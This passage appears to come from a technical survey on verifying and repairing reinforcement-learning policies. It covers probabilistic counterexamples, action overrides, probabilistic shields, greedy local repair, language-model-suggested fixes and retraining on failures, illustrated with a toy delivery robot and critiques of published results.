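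The direction of the largest effect is surprising, because a network that receives 0 for fresh stock should order more and so make shortages rarer. COOL-MC's rule for forbidden actions may explain this, since it would replace any order that exceeds the store's capacity with no order. Alternatively, the network may respond badly to inputs unlike those in its training. Labelling the states with the pruned network's orders would help to distinguish these explanations. The difference matters for repair because the first explanation would put part of the fault in the surrounding software.

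Pruning the pending-order feature changes neither probability. Gross suggests that the policy has learned to infer what it needs from the stock. A simpler explanation is that, in this model, the previous order has arrived and counts as fresh stock by the time the policy chooses again, so the feature adds no information.

Yet the policy takes only about 9.5 steps on average to reach a state where the pending order ranks first by permutation importance. A feature can therefore change the network's output more than any other feature in some states and still have no effect on risk. This can happen because every second step in the model only draws the day's demand, and the network's choice there makes no difference.

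PCTL queries about stock levels showed that, with probability 0.015, the policy runs out of stock without the level first falling below 5 units. These cases make up about half of all stockouts, and a warning at 5 units would come too late for them.

Gross also replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6. The policy chooses 14 in 11.8% of states, but the probability of running out changed only from 0.029 to 0.0287. Gross concludes that the policy places these orders when stock is already ample. The policy may also reach those states rarely, or order more the next day after observing the lower stock.

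### Feature scores inside a counterexample

None of these studies calculates feature scores only for the states in a minimal critical subsystem. The bridge study comes close by calculating saliency only for states with one bridge in poor condition, but Gross chose those states by hand, and most of them may contribute little to the failure probability. Gross and Spieker compare 22 "critical" taxi states with 184 others, calling a state critical if the network's scores for its best and worst actions differ by at least 100. This criterion relies on the network's own estimates, which may be wrong about which states are dangerous.

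The nearest precedent is *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, which fits a decision tree to the policy in a counterexample. The method gives more weight to decisions in states that the policy is likely to visit and ignores irrelevant ones. Each branch tests a feature, so an engineer can read off which values lead to which action. The tree only has to reproduce known decisions, so overfitting is not the problem it usually is in machine learning. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) extends the idea by taking possible tests directly from the guards in the PRISM model. A tree fitted to a neural policy describes what the policy does in the states used to fit the tree, but it doesn't explain how the network computes the choice.

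Restricting saliency scores to a critical subsystem would keep harmless states from obscuring the cause of a violation. Suppose 500 of the bridge policy's 22,394 states formed a critical subsystem, and a feature had a saliency of 10 in those states and 0.5 elsewhere. Its average over the whole chain would be 0.71, lower than the average for bridge 3's condition, so an engineer reading the global ranking would probably overlook it. The engineer would need to compare scores inside and outside the subsystem, because a feature that ranks first everywhere, like the previous dose in the sepsis study, does not explain why these states are dangerous.

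Remapping a feature only within the subsystem would add causal evidence. In the deadline example, the delivery robot's smallest subsystem contains the start and the ledge. Giving the network a deadline of 10 minutes only at the start lowers the unsafe probability from 0.12 to 0.025, while giving it only on the ledge lowers the probability to 0.108. The engineer would learn that the deadline causes the violation, almost entirely through the choice of route. The engineer has to compute these probabilities on a rebuilt chain, because the long route goes through the corridor, which is outside the subsystem.

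The scores would also depend on the subsystem, because a feature that causes harm elsewhere in the chain could score low. Features that rank highly in most of the counterexamples found with blocking clauses would be better candidates for repair than features that rank highly in only one.

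## Changing or blocking single decisions without retraining

Once engineers know which decision causes the risk, they can override it without changing the network's weights. For the delivery robot, one override is enough. When the network picks short at the start, the software takes long instead. This lowers the unsafe probability from 0.12 to 0.025 and doesn't change the choices in the corridor or on the ledge. An override can be permanent, like this one, or come from a shield, which checks the policy's actions while the policy runs.

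### Early repairs of learned robot policies

Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella developed this kind of repair with several colleagues in the 2010s, mostly for robots. In *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* (2013), Pathak, Pulina and colleagues trained the humanoid robot iCub in a simulator to reach for objects close to obstacles. They then used probabilistic model checking to find and correct behaviour that could cause collisions.

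Pathak, Metta and colleagues, in *Verification of Agents learning through Reinforcement*, describe the procedure step by step for a simulated robot arm that defends the goal in air hockey. The policy is a table, not a neural network. For each state s and action a, the table holds a score Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward. The policy picks actions at random with these probabilities:

π(s, a) = e^(κ·Q(s, a)) / Σ e^(κ·Q(s, b)), summed over all available actions b

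The number κ controls how strongly the policy favors actions with high scores. Lowering an action's score in one state makes that action less likely there and doesn't affect choices in other states. Suppose the delivery robot used such a table with κ = 1, gave *short* a score of 2 and *long* a score of 1, and always picked *careful* and *fast* later. It would take the short route with probability 0.73, and its unsafe probability would be 0.094. Lowering the score of *short* to 1.3 would reduce these probabilities to 0.57 and just under 0.08.

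The repair is a loop:

1. Build a Markov chain from the policy and from the transition frequencies observed in the simulator.
2. Compute the unsafe probability with a model checker.
3. Set a target slightly below that probability and use COMICS to find a counterexample to it.
4. Change the scores along the counterexample's paths, with larger changes closer to the unsafe state.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the target has no counterexample, then lower the target, and continue until it is below the safety bound.

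A counterexample's paths can include good decisions as well as bad ones. With a target of 0.11, the delivery robot's counterexample must contain both paths to a fall, one of which goes through the corridor. A repair that lowered every score along that path would make the robot choose "careful" less often and "hurry" more often, which increases the risk. Pathak, Metta and colleagues also warn that a repair can make the policy worse at its task, although they report that this was avoidable in their experiments.

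Later work tried the approach in other settings. Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella (2015), in *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction*, describe the earlier test cases as "relatively simple and confined". In their own scenario, a robot moves from the factory to a home, where its user may adjust it and introduce unsafe behaviour that needs another repair. *Verification and repair of control policies for safe reinforcement learning* (2017) compares several kinds of repair on an artificially generated task and reports that its own method works better than comparable ones. The difficulty of an artificial task is easy to vary, but results on one are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a large neural policy.

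### Repairing one state at a time

Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues (2015), in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, avoid harmful changes by testing each one against the unsafe probabilities that the model checker has already computed. Let x(s) be the unsafe probability from state s, P the current transition probabilities and P′ the new ones. A change is a local repair if every state it alters satisfies

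Σ P′(s, s′) · x(s′) < Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′), summed over the next states s′

The policy must move to safer states on average. A local repair may change transition probabilities but may not add or remove transitions. Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues prove that each local repair lowers the unsafe probability of at least one state and raises it for none. This also follows from the visit-weighted identity.

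Their program finds the most probable path to harm and starts with the last state on it that it can repair. It works backwards because a repair near the end of a path changes the risk at every state before it, which could make a repair already made to an earlier state unnecessary or even wrong.

For the delivery robot, this order changes the policy in two states when changing one would have been enough. The most probable unsafe path goes from the start to the ledge, so the program first replaces fast with slow at the ledge. That lowers the unsafe probability to 0.108, still too high. The program then moves to the start and makes the robot take the long route about 33% of the time, which lowers the probability to 0.08. Changing only the start would also have worked, with the long route taken about 42% of the time.

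In the main experiment, a robot on a square grid had to reach a goal without entering fatal cells. Its policy came from reinforcement learning, and the repair aimed to reduce the probability of entering a fatal cell to at most 0.001. The program had 2,700 seconds for each run.

| Grid | States | Repairs between checks | Time | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48×48 | 2,305 | 1 | 1.8 s | 0.159 | 0.001 |
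| 128×128 | 16,385 | 1 | 24 s | 0.150 | 0.001 |
| 256×256 | 65,537 | 1 | 193 s | 0.130 | 0.000 |
| 512×512 | 262,145 | 1 | out of time | 0.168 | 0.101 |
| 512×512 | 262,145 | 20 | 167 s | 0.168 | 0 |
| 1024×1024 | 1,048,577 | 1 | out of time | 0.105 | 0.104 |
| 1024×1024 | 1,048,577 | 100 | 407 s | 0.105 | 0.036 |

The repairs took milliseconds. Almost all the time went on model checking and choosing the next state, so making 20 or 100 repairs between checks saved a lot of time but made the result less precise. On the 512×512 grid, the program overshot the target and removed all the risk, which may have required more changes than necessary. On the largest grid, it stopped with the risk at 0.036, well above the target.

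On the 128×128 grid, the program made 80 repairs, so it changed the policy in at most 80 of 16,385 states. But Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues do not report how often the robot still reached its goal. A policy would also have a low probability of entering a fatal cell if it stayed near the start, as the language model did on the frozen lake.

They state a second theorem that when no local repair is left, no choice of parameters can lower the unsafe probability further without adding or removing transitions. This is true if each adjustable parameter affects only one state, as in a table of scores. They state it for shared parameters too, but it can fail there. Suppose a run enters room A with probability 0.9 and room B with probability 0.1, and a single parameter x sets the probability of harm to 0.5 − x in A and 0.5 + x in B. At x = 0, any change to x that lowers the probability of harm in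 one room raises it in the other, so no local repair exists. Yet x = 0.4 would lower the total probability of harm from 0.5 to 0.18.

A neural network's weights are shared parameters of this kind, because each weight can affect the action in every state. The second theorem therefore supports overriding a network's actions state by state, but not adjusting its weights.

### Asking a language model for a better action

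Greedy repair chooses a change using numbers from the model checker. Gross and Spieker instead asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model from 2023, to choose the change. Their test policy controlled a robot that cleans rooms, manages its battery and avoids collisions. They kept this environment private so that the language model could not have seen it in training.

COOL-MC first builds the policy's induced chain, from which the method extracts every state-action pair that can lead directly to a violation. For each pair, the language model is given a description of the environment, the state and the action, and asked what went wrong. It returns an explanation and an alternative action. COOL-MC then replaces the policy's actions in those pairs with the alternatives, rebuilds the chain and computes the new probability of a violation.

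Gross and Spieker tried two descriptions of the environment, one in ordinary English and one in PRISM code. As a baseline, they always took the policy's second-ranked action.

| Unsafe event | Original policy | Language model, English | Language model, PRISM | Second-favourite action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| Charging wrongly | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
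| Leaving a room wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Idling wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 |

The energy results show why the second check is necessary. Two of the methods lowered the probability of running out of energy, but taking the second-favourite action raised it. A network ranks actions by expected reward, so its second-ranked action may be more dangerous than its first. In the last row, the PRISM version more than doubled the risk. An engineer who re-verifies the policy can discard a change that raises the risk before it reaches the robot.

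The language model with the English description did no better than the simple baseline except in the energy row. Its result for energy also depended heavily on the prompt. A description written for this requirement reduced the probability to 0.265, compared with 0.406 for the general description used in the table. Gross and Spieker reviewed the first 44 explanations for the energy requirement and judged about three quarters correct, meaning that both the explanation and the proposed action made sense.

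Since the MDP was available, Storm could have computed the best action for each extracted state. The comparison does not include this option or the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a language model can suggest and explain repairs than that it is the right tool for choosing them. The poor results with PRISM are also out of date, because newer language models in Gross's 2026 study received PRISM models and wrote whole networks that achieved the best possible probabilities.

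The method's main limitation is that it changes only the last action before a violation, and a stronger language model would not remove that limitation. Reducing the probability of running out of energy to 0.406 is a clear improvement, but in the remaining failures the robot may have made its real mistake several steps earlier, when it still had enough charge to reach safety.

### Backtracking to an earlier decision

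ReachECO, a repair method from Kresse and colleagues, searches for that earlier mistake. It works on systems with continuous states, such as a car's exact position and speed, but the controller must divide the states into finitely many cells and take the same action everywhere in a cell. Kresse and colleagues use a kind of controller that engineers can train much like a neural network and then convert exactly into a digital circuit.

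The method moves forward in time and calculates a set of boxes that contains every state the system could reach at each step. The boxes are slightly too large, so they may include states that the system never reaches, but they leave none out. If a box can lead to an unsafe state, the repair begins:

1. Look for another action that is safe for the whole box over the next step.
2. If none exists, go back one step and look for an action that permits two safe steps. If that fails too, go back again and require three, and so on.
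3. Record every safe continuation found. When several failures need repairs, search for one assignment of actions to cells that satisfies them all, and prefer assignments close to the original controller.
4. Recalculate the boxes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The third step is necessary because two failures may require different actions in the same cell. If the conflict can't be resolved, the method backtracks further. The finished patch is a small additional circuit that detects the repaired cells and adds a correction to the controller's output. The output is unchanged in all other cells.

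Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three tasks. In adaptive cruise control, a car must not hit the vehicle ahead. In Docking2D, a spacecraft must steer to a docking point, and in Car2D, a car must drive past two obstacles to a goal.

| Task | Controllers repaired or certified | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, losing set known | 5 of 5 | 8.2% on average | 2 s on average |
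| Cruise control, losing set unknown | 5 of 5 | 12.6% on average | 19 s on average |
| Docking2D | 3 of 3 | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15, 23 and 65 minutes |
| Car2D | 1 of 1 | 39 | 42 s |

The cruise-control results hold for an unlimited time, and the repaired controllers also earned more reward, averaging 3,861 instead of 2,434. Fine-tuning the same controllers on failures found by a verifier also led to certified safety when the losing set was known, but it took 25 seconds and changed about 97% of the cells. A second fine-tuning method, which was given only the unsafe states, produced no controller that was safe in all test runs. That method used ordinary neural networks, so its results are not fully comparable.

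In Docking2D, the third controller was safe in only 75.9% of sampled runs before its repair, which changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The Car2D controller had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but its proof failed at the third step. Some of the 39 changes to it were in places that the sampled runs almost never visited. These changes may prevent rare accidents, or they may only compensate for boxes that were too large.

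The number of steps the method has to go back varies greatly between tasks. In Car2D, it ran 1,358 searches that looked one step ahead, 88 that looked two steps ahead and 7 that looked three, so a repair limited to the last action would have dealt with most of these failures. In the larger cruise-control test, some searches had to look at least 11 steps ahead, because a car that is going too fast must start braking long before a collision. Searches that deep take a lot of computation, and the method could complete them only when full braking was the sole alternative it considered or when it already had the losing set.

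Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns is safe in the model for the certified period. They also prove that the procedure always ends, which retraining loops generally don't guarantee. The proof assumes finitely many cells, actions and time steps, and a solver that always finds a joint repair if one exists. The procedure may end by returning "unknown", but if it tries every action, it finds a repair whenever some assignment of actions to cells is safe according to its boxes.

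ReachECO guarantees safety in the worst case and does not use probabilities. If a box overlaps an unsafe state, the controller fails the check, however unlikely that outcome is. Even the safest policy for the delivery robot leads to a fall in 2.25% of deliveries, so a worst-case method would find no acceptable repair, although the requirement permits falls in 8%. When a worst-case method succeeds, its guarantee is stronger than a probabilistic bound because it doesn't depend on how likely each starting state or disturbance is.

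### Shields that block risky actions

Kresse and colleagues compare their patches to a shield that engineers compute in advance and build into the controller. An ordinary shield is separate from the policy and either allows or replaces each action the policy selects. Some shields enforce a rule that must hold in every run, so they have the same problem as other worst-case methods. If the delivery robot's shield blocked every action that could eventually lead to a fall, it would block both routes at the start.

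A probabilistic shield instead measures how risky each action is. Let v(s, a) be the unsafe probability if the system takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. Let v*(s) be the lowest of these values in state s. A relative rule with a factor δ between 0 and 1 blocks action a if

δ · v(s, a) > v*(s)

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions. The shield in the sepsis study worked this way during training, replacing every suboptimal treatment. With δ = 0, the shield blocks nothing, and with δ = 0.5, it blocks any action whose risk is more than twice the lowest risk available in that state.

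For the delivery robot, whose safest choice on the ledge is slow, the rule gives:

| State | Action | v | 0.5 · v | v* | Result with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | short | 0.108 | 0.054 | 0.0225 | blocked |
| s0 (start) | long | 0.0225 | 0.01125 | 0.0225 | allowed |
| s1 (corridor) | careful | 0.0225 | 0.01125 | 0.0225 | allowed |
| s1 (corridor) | hurry | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.0225 | blocked |
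| s2 (ledge) | fast | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | allowed |
| s2 (ledge) | slow | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.45 | allowed |

The trained robot proposes "short" at the start, and the shield replaces it with "long". The unsafe probability is then 0.025, the same as with the single exception and well below the bound of 0.08.

The relative rule allows *fast* on the ledge even though that action has the highest risk in the table. Blocking it would achieve little because the ledge is dangerous whatever the robot does. An absolute rule, which blocks every action with a risk above a fixed limit such as 0.08, would reject both actions on the ledge, so it would need an exception to leave the robot an action there.

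A shield also has to calculate risk over enough future steps. Some shields do part of this calculation at run time and may cover only the next few steps to save time. Neither route from the start can end in a fall after one step, so a one-step shield would allow both. A two-step shield would detect the direct path over the ledge and assign the short route a risk of 0.09.

### Why limits on single actions do not limit the total

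The value v assumes that the system acts as safely as possible after the action. The actual policy may take another risk at the next step, and the shield may allow that too. Every decision can then pass the test even though the total risk exceeds the safety bound.

Suppose a robot has to pass 20 corners. At each one, it falls with probability 0.003 if it goes slowly and 0.005 if it goes quickly. Going quickly at the first corner and slowly at all the others gives a total risk of about 0.060. This is below an absolute limit of 0.08 and less than twice the lowest possible risk of 0.058, so a rule based on either threshold allows the quick action. Both rules also allow it at every later corner, including the last, where 0.005 is still less than twice 0.003. But a robot that always goes quickly falls with probability 1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095, which violates a bound of 0.08.

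Changing δ doesn't solve the problem in general, because δ compares actions within one state and has no fixed relation to the bound. For the delivery robot, any δ above about 0.21 blocks the short route. With δ = 0.2, the shield allows every action, and the trained policy's unsafe probability remains 0.12. The rule can also be too strict. If a state has an action with no risk, every δ above 0 blocks all the others, even one that leads to harm in only one run in a million.

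Engineers can close this gap by checking the shielded system as a whole. If the shield will always protect the same policy, they can build the chain induced by the policy and shield together and compute its unsafe probability. To cover any policy, they can keep every action the shield allows and compute the highest unsafe probability, as COOL-MC does for permissive policies. For the delivery robot with δ = 0.5, the only choice left is between fast and slow on the ledge, so the highest value is 0.025, and no policy behind this shield can violate the bound in the model. For the 20 corners, the same check gives 0.095, so the shield is too weak.

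This guarantee for every policy is the main advantage of a shield over a list of exceptions. If someone later replaces the network, the delivery robot's shield still works, whereas an exception at the start would not prevent a new network from picking hurry in the corridor. However, computing v requires the lowest unsafe probability in every state the policy might enter, so the engineer needs the full MDP, or at least a large part of it.

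Some recent designs avoid assigning a risk to every action. Kresse and colleagues describe one that Maderbacher and colleagues published in 2025. It lets a high-performing controller act only inside a region from which engineers have proved that the system can recover. Outside that region, a simpler baseline controller takes over. The design therefore specifies what to do after blocking an action, which a list of forbidden actions does not. ReachECO needs neither a backup controller nor any safety calculation at run time, but its patches apply only to the controller they were computed for.

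### Running the shield only where the policy needs it

Checking every action can slow a system down, especially if the shield has to solve a new problem at each step. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reduces this delay by checking the policy before deployment. Verification tools divide the possible inputs into regions where the policy is safe and regions where it may not be. Clustering then compresses the possibly unsafe regions into a compact description, so the software can quickly test whether the current input lies in one of them and run the shield only if it does.

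With δ = 0.5, the delivery robot's trained policy proposes a blocked action only at the start. A shielded run contains 2.05 decisions on average: one at the start, one in the corridor and 0.05 on the ledge. Running the shield only at the start would therefore cut the number of checks by about half without changing the robot's behavior.

Corsi and colleagues tested the method on two robot-navigation tasks. For each policy, they measured how much of the time the shield was active and how much computing time it added, and they report that the method significantly reduced the added time. The reduction depends on the policy, because one with many unsafe regions keeps the shield running most of the time. It also depends on how long the shield takes to run. If a shield only looks up an action in a table, testing whether to activate it may take as long as using it.

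This approach turns the shield off in regions that the tools classify as safe, so its safety depends on those classifications being correct. Corsi and colleagues combine formal verification, which covers every input in a region, with a faster probabilistic tool that estimates safety from samples. They skipped the formal step in one of the two tasks, where a robot navigates without a map, so the method could have missed a small unsafe region there, although the measured time savings are still valid. The regions are also specific to one network, so engineers have to recompute them whenever they retrain the policy.

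## Retraining the policy on counterexamples

Overrides and shields leave the network as it is. If the delivery robot's network picks the short route because it has misjudged a deadline, an override at the start does not prevent the same mistake on an unmodelled route. Retraining changes the network's weights, so a correction learned in a few states can carry over to similar ones. It can also change choices that were already safe, so an engineer has to check the whole policy again.

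### Small simulators built from counterexamples

The clearest use of minimal probabilistic counterexamples in training comes from Ji and Filieri. Their agent starts with no model of its environment and learns that a state is unsafe only by entering it. Training alternates between the real environment and small simulations of the agent's failures:

1. The agent explores the environment, and the program records every transition.
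2. After each episode, a statistical test estimates whether the agent is violating its safety bound. If it probably is, exploration stops.
3. The program groups the recorded states into boxes and builds an abstract MDP from them.
4. An optimiser extracts several small counterexamples from this MDP.
5. The agent trains offline inside each counterexample and receives a penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe state.
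6. The program resets the test, and exploration resumes.

The test in step 2 keeps a probability distribution over the unsafe probability and updates it after every episode. Suppose the delivery robot trained this way with a bound of 0.08, and the program initially treated all unsafe probabilities as equally plausible. After four falls in 50 deliveries, the chance that the robot's unsafe probability exceeds 0.08 would be 61%, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. In their main experiments, Ji and Filieri stop exploration when the odds pass 1 to 1, after a minimum of 50 episodes, so four falls would be enough to stop it. With a threshold of 10 to 1, it would take seven falls.

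Each box in step 3 covers a range of values for every state variable. The boxes must cover all the unsafe states the agent has visited, but they may include some safe ones, up to a limit of 5% or 15% depending on the environment. The program then merges neighbouring boxes with nearly the same transition probabilities. This leaves large boxes in safe areas and smaller ones near unsafe states.

In step 5, the counterexample fixes one action for each box. The simulator draws the next box at random and then looks in the records for a real transition between the same two boxes, which it passes to the agent. If it finds none, it discards the run. The agent learns from these transitions by Q-learning, which keeps a score for each action in each state and updates it after every step:

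new score = (1 − α) · old score + α · (reward + γ · best score in the next state)

The learning rate α controls how far one step moves the score. In continuous environments, a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN) computes the scores.

The delivery robot shows why the agent needs several counterexamples. Suppose its scores are 0.8 for short, 0.4 for long, 0.5 for fast and 0.45 for slow, with α = 0.5, γ = 1 and a penalty of −1 for a fall. The smallest counterexample contains short and fast. One simulated fall lowers the score of fast to 0.5·0.5 + 0.5·(−1) = −0.25. But the score of short depends on the best action on the ledge, which is now slow. Repeating the simulation never lowers the score of short below 0.45, so the robot still prefers short to long.

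If the optimiser then blocks the action *fast*, it finds a second counterexample, *short* followed by *slow*, with a probability of 0.2 · 0.45 = 0.09. A simulated fall on this path lowers the score of *slow* to −0.275. The best score on the ledge is now −0.25, and one more simulated run lowers the score of *short* from about 0.45 to 0.1. The robot then switches to the long route.

These simulations exaggerate the danger because every run that the simulator doesn't discard or cut short ends in harm. An action that rarely leads to a fall can therefore receive the same penalty as one that usually does. Exploration can correct this later because offline training lowers an action's score without forbidding it. Ji and Filieri warn that triggering offline training too readily can still produce an agent that stays in safe areas and fails at its task.

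### What the two propositions guarantee

Ji and Filieri's first proposition states that the boxes' error in counting safe states as unsafe eventually falls below any chosen limit, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. This requires the agent to keep taking random actions with some positive probability, so that it eventually reaches every reachable state. The boxes must also be able to separate the safe states from the unsafe ones, which can be impossible because the boxes have a minimum size. Ji and Filieri acknowledge that a narrow safe gap between two unsafe areas may remain misclassified even after the agent has visited it.

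According to the second proposition, training eventually converges to a policy that earns the highest possible reward and meets the safety bound, if such a policy exists. The argument requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often and the abstract model to converge. No agent can meet the first requirement in a continuous environment, so the proposition has little relevance to the experiments with neural networks.

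The condition on the reward also limits the proposition's value for repair. If every reward-maximising policy violates the bound, Ji and Filieri expect the scores to oscillate and the agent to eventually converge to an unsafe policy. Suppose the delivery robot's reward favours speed so strongly that short and fast are the best actions. Offline training might then reduce falls for a while, but the engineer would still have to change the reward, for example by using a penalty large enough to satisfy Nangue Tasse and colleagues' theorem.

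### Safety rates during training

Ji and Filieri tested the method in four environments. In DiscreteGrid, an agent must reach two goals in order, and 15% of its moves go in a random direction. HybridGrid has the same layout but continuous positions and random step lengths. FrozenLake8x8 is a slippery lake on which only a third of moves go as intended. MarsRover uses terrain from Melas Chasma, a canyon on Mars. They compared the method with ordinary Q-learning in the two discrete environments and with DQN in the two continuous ones. The learning curves average 10 runs.

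The safety rate is the share of episodes without harm. The target is 1 minus the safety bound, so a bound of 0.2 gives a target of 0.8.

| Environment | Target | Rate without counterexamples | Rate with counterexamples | Relative gain | Solver time per counterexample | Counterexamples per offline phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 0.80 | 0.299 | 0.572 | 91% | 0.08 s | 6 |
| FrozenLake8x8 | 0.65 | 0.339 | 0.443 | 31% | 0.71 s | 11 |
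| HybridGrid | 0.80 | 0.548 | 0.687 | 25% | 2.31 s | 19 |
| MarsRover | 0.80 | 0.681 | 0.775 | 14% | 3.87 s | 21 |

The paper's main result is a 40.3% average increase in safe episodes, the mean of the relative increases in the four environments. Without DiscreteGrid, the mean is only 23%. The abstract incorrectly describes the 40.3% as a reduction in safety violations. The share of unsafe episodes fell by 39%, 16%, 31% and 29% in the four environments, or by 29% on average.

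All four rates are below their targets. The final policies may still satisfy their bounds, because the rates appear to cover all of training, including the early episodes when the agent was still discovering what was unsafe. Ji and Filieri report that the rate in DiscreteGrid did pass its target, and that this environment needed no offline training after the first 1,000 episodes.

The rates also come from an agent that sometimes acts at random to explore, whereas the finished policy always takes the highest-scoring action. The finished policy could therefore be safer than the rates suggest, but Ji and Filieri do not report model checking it. FrozenLake8x8 has only 64 states and known transition probabilities, so a model checker could have computed the finished policy's exact unsafe probability almost immediately.

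Based on the averages in the table, optimisation took about half a second per offline phase in DiscreteGrid and 81 seconds in MarsRover. Rewards were similar with and without counterexamples in most environments, though in MarsRover the agent's reward was 0.86 instead of 0.947.

Ji and Filieri also compared their method with an earlier one that adjusts the reward during exploration to discourage unsafe behaviour. The average gain over that method is 29.1%, but this covers only the two discrete environments, where the gains were 48% and 10%. The 10% gain, on the frozen lake, depends on the settings. With the test's threshold at 10 to 1, their method's safety rate was between 0.368 and 0.396, slightly below the earlier method's 0.401. There is good evidence that counterexamples reduced harm during training in these small environments, but it does not establish that the resulting policies meet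 a given bound.

### Counterexamples as evidence about the reward

Zhou and Li use counterexamples to correct the reward. In apprenticeship learning, the agent infers the reward from an expert's demonstrations. It assumes that the reward in a state is a weighted sum of known features, such as closeness to certain cells, and looks for suitable weights ω. Ordinary apprenticeship learning picks the weights under which the expert outperforms the agent's earlier policies by the most. But successful demonstrations may not reveal which cells are dangerous, as the 64-cell grid showed.

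Zhou and Li therefore choose weights that also make safe policies look better than the counterexamples. Let μ be the discounted total of each feature, averaged over the runs of a policy or over the paths in a counterexample. The program looks for the ω that maximises the smallest value of:

ω · [ k·(μ_expert − μ_safe) + (1 − k)·(μ_safe′ − μ_counterexample) ]

Here "safe" and "safe′" can be any two policies that have already met the bound, and k is between 0 and 1. With k = 1 the agent only imitates the expert, and a smaller k gives more weight to avoiding the counterexamples.

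For each new set of weights, the program computes an optimal policy, and the model checker PRISM computes that policy's unsafe probability. If the policy violates the bound, COMICS finds a minimal set of paths in the policy's induced chain, and the program adds this counterexample and lowers k. If the policy meets the bound, the program adds it to the safe candidates and resets k to 1. The search ends when a safe policy is close enough to the expert or when lowering k further produces no new safe policy.

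The program returns only policies that have passed the check, so its result always meets the bound in the model. It needs one safe policy to start, but that policy can be useless, such as one that stays in the first cell. On the grid, imitation alone gave an unsafe probability of 82.6%. The method reduced this to 19.0% for a bound of 20% and to 4.2% for a bound of 5%.

Zhou and Li also tested the method on a version of the cart-pole task in which a run is unsafe if the pole leans too far while the cart is away from the centre. The agent should keep the pole up as long as possible, up to 200 steps.

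| Policy | Unsafe probability in the model | Average steps in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 49.1% | 165 |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 |
| Bound of 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| Bound of 25% | 9.3% | 136 |
| Bound of 20% | 17.2% | 122 |
| Bound of 15% | 6.9% | 118 |
| Bound of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Bound of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |

Every policy meets its bound, but the search doesn't reliably find the best compromise between safety and performance. The policy for a bound of 10% also satisfies the 20% and 30% bounds, and it is both safer and better at the task than the policies found for them. Very strict bounds can also make the task impossible to complete. In a second task, a car must climb out of a valley without exceeding speed limits near the top. With a bound of 20%, its probability of behaving unsafely was 4.9%, but it never reached the top within the time limit.

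PRISM computed the table's unsafe probabilities on an MDP built from sampled data, while the average steps come from 5,000 runs in the simulator. Zhou and Li could have tested the MDP by counting the unsafe runs among those 5,000, but their tables do not include this count.

However good the model is, the inferred reward can penalise a danger only if the features distinguish it from safe places. If the delivery robot's features had the same values at the ledge as in the corridor, no choice of weights could give the ledge a lower reward than the corridor.

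### Moving a trained network away from its failures

Zhou and Li's policies are tables computed from a model. *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021) instead corrects an already trained neural network. The method needs only a simulator, and a counterexample is a single run that violates the safety requirement.

To find runs that break the requirement, the method varies the starting conditions and physical properties, such as the length of the pole. It gives each run a score, which is negative if the run breaks the requirement. Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate, fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next test. The search removes failures it has already found so that it can find others.

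For each failing run, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta go back to the states before the first unsafe choice and train a second network from there, with an added penalty for violations. They then move the original network towards the second network's actions near the failures. They do this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a training algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They also considered letting the second network override the original one, but expected this to change the policy more and lose more reward.

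They compared the result with three networks trained from scratch, all with a penalty for violations. One was trained on ordinary runs, one only on the failing runs, and one on both. The table gives the number of failures the search found for each.

| Task | Ordinary runs | Failing runs only | Both | Corrected original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 179 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 89 | 102 | 0 | 89 |
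| Two-legged walker | 45 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 42 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

The network trained only on failing runs failed in ways the original did not, because it lacked the rest of what the original had learned. Not counting the original network's training, the correction took fewer training steps than training from scratch on both kinds of run. For the walker, it took about 2.8 million steps instead of 8 million.

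The pendulum result is unclear. The text reports that the search found no failures in any corrected policy, but the table lists 89 for the corrected pendulum policy, the same number as for the network trained on ordinary runs. This may be a copying error. For the other three tasks, the paper provides good evidence that training on selected failures can remove the failures that the same search can find.

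Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta acknowledge that finding no failures in 200 tests does not prove that a policy is safe. If the tests were random, 200 successes would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 1.5%. A targeted search usually finds failures sooner, but its tests are not a random sample, so its 200 successes cannot show that a policy meets a probabilistic safety bound.

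*Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey, 2023) extends the method to several agents and distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the agents can avoid the violation and still reach their goal, the second network trains on both reward and safety. If they can stay safe only by giving up the goal, it trains on safety alone from the last state before the violation. If a run starts in an unsafe state, the program marks it as irrecoverable.

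### A critic that predicts safety

Simulating complete runs after every change to a policy is slow, so Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose training a second network, called a safety critic, to estimate the lowest safety margin that the policy will reach from each state. A negative margin means that the policy will enter an unsafe state.

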